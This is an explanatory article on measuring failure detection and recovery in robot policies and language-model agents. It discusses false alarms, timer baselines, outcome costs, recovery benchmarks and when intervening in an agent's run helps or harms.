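A monitor's false-alarm rate can be much lower per camera frame than per run. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to recognize when a robot arm's run had gone wrong, and it gave a false alarm on about 13 percent of normal frames. If frames were independent, a run of 20 normal frames would have a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the per-frame rate isn't enough to calculate how much lower. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three high scores in a row, and Rotman and colleagues' system also requires several.

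Irreversible failures are hard to measure because they should be rare. If the delivery robot stays out of the canal in 100 test runs, it could still have a 3 percent chance of falling in on each run, since a robot with that chance would complete all 100 runs without falling in about one time in 20.

### Alarms that only measure time

In many tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until time runs out. A timer that raises an alarm after a fixed period can then catch most failures without using a sensor. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared such a timer with FIPER, a detector introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). The timer matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On PushT, in which a robot pushes a block into position, the timer scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. In a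 separate experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the timer's score from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.965.

One remedy is time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for late alarms. A detected failure earns

1 − (step of the first alarm) / (maximum number of steps − 1)

With PushT's limit of 38 steps, an alarm at step 5 scores 0.86 and an alarm at step 30 scores 0.19. The clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on this measure.

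Another remedy is to compare only runs still in progress at the same moment. The clock gives all of those runs the same value, so it scores exactly 0.5. A quarter of the way through PushT's time limit, FIPER scored 0.533, which was not clearly better than chance.

Detection delay and false alarms also depend on each other. The FIPER paper found that thresholds set by conformal prediction gave fewer false alarms but flagged failures much later. A developer should therefore report both figures at the same threshold, since each could otherwise come from the threshold where it looks best.

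### When fewer failures cost more

Suppose a recovery method halves the delivery robot's irreversible failures but triples its unfinished runs. The invented figures below are for 100 runs in which the robot leaves the path. Penalties are in arbitrary units, and a delivered parcel has a penalty of zero.

| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 70 | 60 |
| Robot lost in the canal | 20 | 10 |
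| Run unfinished | 10 | 30 |
| Total cost if a loss costs 100 and an unfinished run costs 5 | 2,050 | 1,150 |
| Total cost if a loss costs 100 and an unfinished run costs 60 | 2,600 | 2,800 |

The method prevents 10 losses and adds 20 unfinished runs, so it is worthwhile only if a loss is more than twice as bad as an unfinished run. The penalty for an unfinished run might be 5 if someone can collect the robot from the grass, and 60 if the robot tends to stop on a road crossing. Some of the safety filters that block uncertain actions also prevent losses but leave more runs unfinished, so a lower failure rate alone doesn't show that they are better.

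False alarms in ordinary runs can also outweigh the method's benefit. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 ordinary runs for every 100 in which it leaves the path, and each false alarm leaves a run unfinished, with a penalty of 5. With the lower penalty for unfinished runs, the method reduces the total penalty on the bank by 900. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent adds 500 to the total, and a rate of 2 percent adds 1,000, which is more than the reduction.

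### Starting the test in a failed state

CARNOVEL and similar tests change the surroundings before a run begins. Three benchmarks from September 2026 instead start the policy after something has gone wrong.

RoboRecover contains 2,000 such scenarios, split equally between two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks called RoboTwin and LIBERO. In each trial, the simulator starts the task normally and replays a recorded series of actions up to the point of trouble. The policy being tested then takes over with the original instruction and a full new allowance of steps. Every policy therefore faces nearly the same state, with objects within 2 mm of their positions in the original run.

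The table shows success rates for the six policies tested on LIBERO. The last column gives published results from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark that changes conditions such as lighting, camera angle, sensor noise and the robot's starting position before the run.

| Policy | Standard start | Recovery | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% | 53.6% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% | 85.7% |
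| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% | 78.5% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% | not available |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% | 82.2% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% | 51.5% |

All six policies succeeded at least 85.17 percent of the time from standard starts, but the best recovery rate was 64.40 percent. UnifoLM, which did best from standard starts, recovered less than half the time. Success under changed conditions doesn't predict recovery well either. Cosmos-Policy did far better than Fast-WAM under changed conditions but slightly worse at recovery, though the difference in recovery is within the margin of error.

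The 64.40 percent depends on how the researchers chose the scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how often robots recover in practice. They kept a scenario only if four policies, all also in the table, recovered from it in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. This removed very easy and nearly hopeless cases, and they also excluded irreversible damage. Of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios, 127 came from runs with random noise added to the robot's actions, and only 42 came from policies failing on their own.

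Policies did especially badly at recovering from their own mistakes. On RoboTwin, where all the scenarios came from natural failures, the policy that had caused the failure recovered in 15 to 20 percent of trials, while the best other policy recovered in 58 to 70 percent. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the researchers discarded points from which the original policy later recovered. Still, a deployed robot mostly has to recover from its own mistakes, so its developer should report its recovery rate for those separately.

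Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested two ways to help π0.5 recover on LIBERO. Restarting the run 30 steps before the trouble raised its recovery rate from 64.4 to 74.0 percent, and letting a specially trained controller take over for 30 steps raised it to 71.2 percent. Rewinding is possible in a simulator, but not for a robot that has slid down a bank. In a small test of human takeover, an operator completed only 82 percent of 50 scenarios.

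### Failures that need more than another try

An average recovery rate can hide the difference between retrying a missed grasp and clearing up a mess. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected 2,178 scenarios from the natural failures of six policies and graded them by what the robot has to do:

- Level 1: repeat the action, because nothing important has moved.
- Level 2: adapt the action, for example to grasp an object that has shifted.
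- Level 3: restore an object the task needs, such as a bowl that has tipped over.
- Level 4: clear away something else that now blocks the task.

Each trial moves the loose objects by up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction and starts with the gripper either open or fully closed. The robot then has 520 steps to finish the original task. The table shows the highest success rate among the six policies at each level.

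| Set of tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 40.8% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 56.4% | 41.9% | 35.2% | 12.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 56.9% | 41.8% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| LIBERO-100 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |

No policy solved any Level 4 trial on LIBERO-100. In one of these failures, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The robot kept reaching for the bottle and pushed the bowl around instead of moving it aside first. Recovery became less likely as the execution length increased from 4 to 32 actions.

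Two of the benchmark's measures need careful interpretation. Recovery degradation is the relative drop in performance after a failure. On LIBERO-Spatial, average success fell from 15.0 to 6.7 percent, a degradation of 55 percent. Recovery consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of the recovery rates on different tasks, so a policy that never recovers on any task gets the maximum score of 1. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy had the highest consistency, 0.88, but some of the lowest recovery rates. Liu and colleagues therefore advise reading consistency together with the success rate.

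After training on human demonstrations of recovery in these scenarios, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 20.8 to 25.4 percent success on the recovery tests, and its success rate from standard starts fell slightly, from 97.1 to 96.6 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy may also need to learn to notice its own failures as they happen. The recovery tests start after the failure, so they can't measure how long a policy takes to notice it. They also include few of the hardest cases.

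### Where the test disturbances come from

A recovery test should use disturbances that occur in practice but differ from the ones the agent trained on. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) aim to meet both requirements with FSR-Bench, a set of 36 recovery scenarios for two-armed robots. They ran policies without a recovery system and measured the policies' errors at each stage of a task, such as how far the gripper was from an object when it closed. They then fitted a probability distribution to these errors. Each test adds a new error drawn from this distribution to an ordinary run, and the physics simulation determines the result. The training disturbances are drawn from a uniform distribution instead.

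CARE helps a policy recover by monitoring the positions of the gripper and objects and giving the policy short corrective instructions. With identical training data, it raised π0's average recovery rate from 38.8 to 57.2 percent on easy scenarios and from 15.8 to 21.2 percent on hard ones, such as a tipped object or an occupied target. Much of the gain on easy scenarios came from one task, lifting a pot, where the rate rose from 30 to 78 percent. The average gain on the other four tasks was 11 percentage points.

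FSR-Bench counts a run as a success if the robot reaches a state from which the task can continue, even if it doesn't complete the task. Its training and test disturbances have different distributions but belong to the same types of failure, so a good score doesn't show that a robot can handle a new type. *EgoRecovery* (2026) has the same limitation and describes its tests as covering transfer between related failures. Drawing errors from observed failures also leaves out anything the policies never encountered, such as the canal.

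In their main results, all three benchmarks count a robot that runs out of time the same as one that breaks something, so they can't be used to fill in the delivery robot's cost table. All three are simulations, and none tests a robot on a slippery floor or with a broken sensor. RoboRecover tests its monitor only on runs that start with the robot already in trouble, so the tests don't show how the monitor would affect a run that was going well.

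### Helping an agent that was doing fine

Researchers have measured that harm in language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or operating apps one step at a time. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a second model to predict whether an agent was about to fail. When the second model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

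Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the disruption rate. Intervention then changes the success rate by

pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a trial on simulated household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82 percent of the time. This agent failed 89 percent of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, and the best method gained 4.7. At that failure rate, a single pass over 50 tasks produces only five or six successes, which gives a very rough estimate of d.

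When failures were less common, undoing actions did harm even though the predictor was accurate. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a failing case as riskier than a successful one 94 percent of the time. Yet undoing actions lowered one agent's success rate on a set of questions from 64 percent to 38 percent.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effect of intervening at different steps of an agent's run. They restarted each of 1,864 recorded runs by two agents, based on Gemma and Qwen, after every step except the last. Each time, they steered the agent by adding a message to its context, such as a critique or a stronger model's choice of next action. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

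On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, uncertainty separated failing from successful runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. At 0.73, the successful run has higher uncertainty than the failing one in about 27 of every 100 random pairs. Among runs that would have succeeded, steering at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. A run scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, so the worst kind of steering made nearly a third of Qwen's otherwise successful runs fail. Some of this loss may come from rerunning the agent rather than from the steering message, because a second attempt from the same step can end differently.

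False alarms matter because most runs may be going well, and steering can ruin them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 65 of 100 runs, and a detector with an AUROC of about 0.71 flags 60 percent of the failing runs and 30 percent of the successful ones. The system then steers 21 failing runs and about 20 successful ones. If steering ruins 32 percent of those successes, about six runs are lost, so the system must rescue about 30 percent of the failing runs it steers to break even. When Li, Duan and colleagues steered every run once, Qwen's success rate on AppWorld fell by 9.9 points.

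Their solution uses the alternative endings to learn how much steering helps at each step. It also caps the share of successful runs that it steers, at a level between 5 and 30 percent chosen from the training runs. This improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average, though Qwen gained only about one point on AppWorld.

Steering the agent helped most in the middle of recoverable runs, while the first step that a judge considered wrong usually came in the last third. The best moment to help was also often different from the moment when the agent was most uncertain. Finding the best moments required restarting each run many times, and the results apply only to the agent, tasks and type of help tested. A developer can't put a delivery robot back on a wet slope in the same way thousands of times, but can still compare ordinary runs with the recovery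 system on and off.

### Tests to require before deployment

The developer should set the pass marks and the costs of each outcome before seeing any results. The tests should include the following:

- Run ordinary tasks with recovery on and off. Count false alarms per run, added stops and successes that the system disrupts.
- Let the agent get into trouble by itself, and measure detection delay, return and completion. Compare its detector with a clock.
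- Start the agent outside the training data of its policy and of its recovery system. Hold back at least one whole type of failure from training.
- Change the dynamics in a familiar place, for example with a wet surface, a heavier load or a weak motor. Check that the agent notices even though its camera images look normal.
- Block, delay and freeze the sensors one at a time. Then present a real surprise to working sensors, such as a dummy pedestrian, and check that the agent doesn't ignore it.
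- Put the agent where it has no safe way back, with a barrier in front of the real hazard. Check that it stops somewhere safe and calls for help early enough for a person to act.
- Repeat the most important tests on real hardware. Report irreversible failures and unfinished runs separately, with the number of trials.
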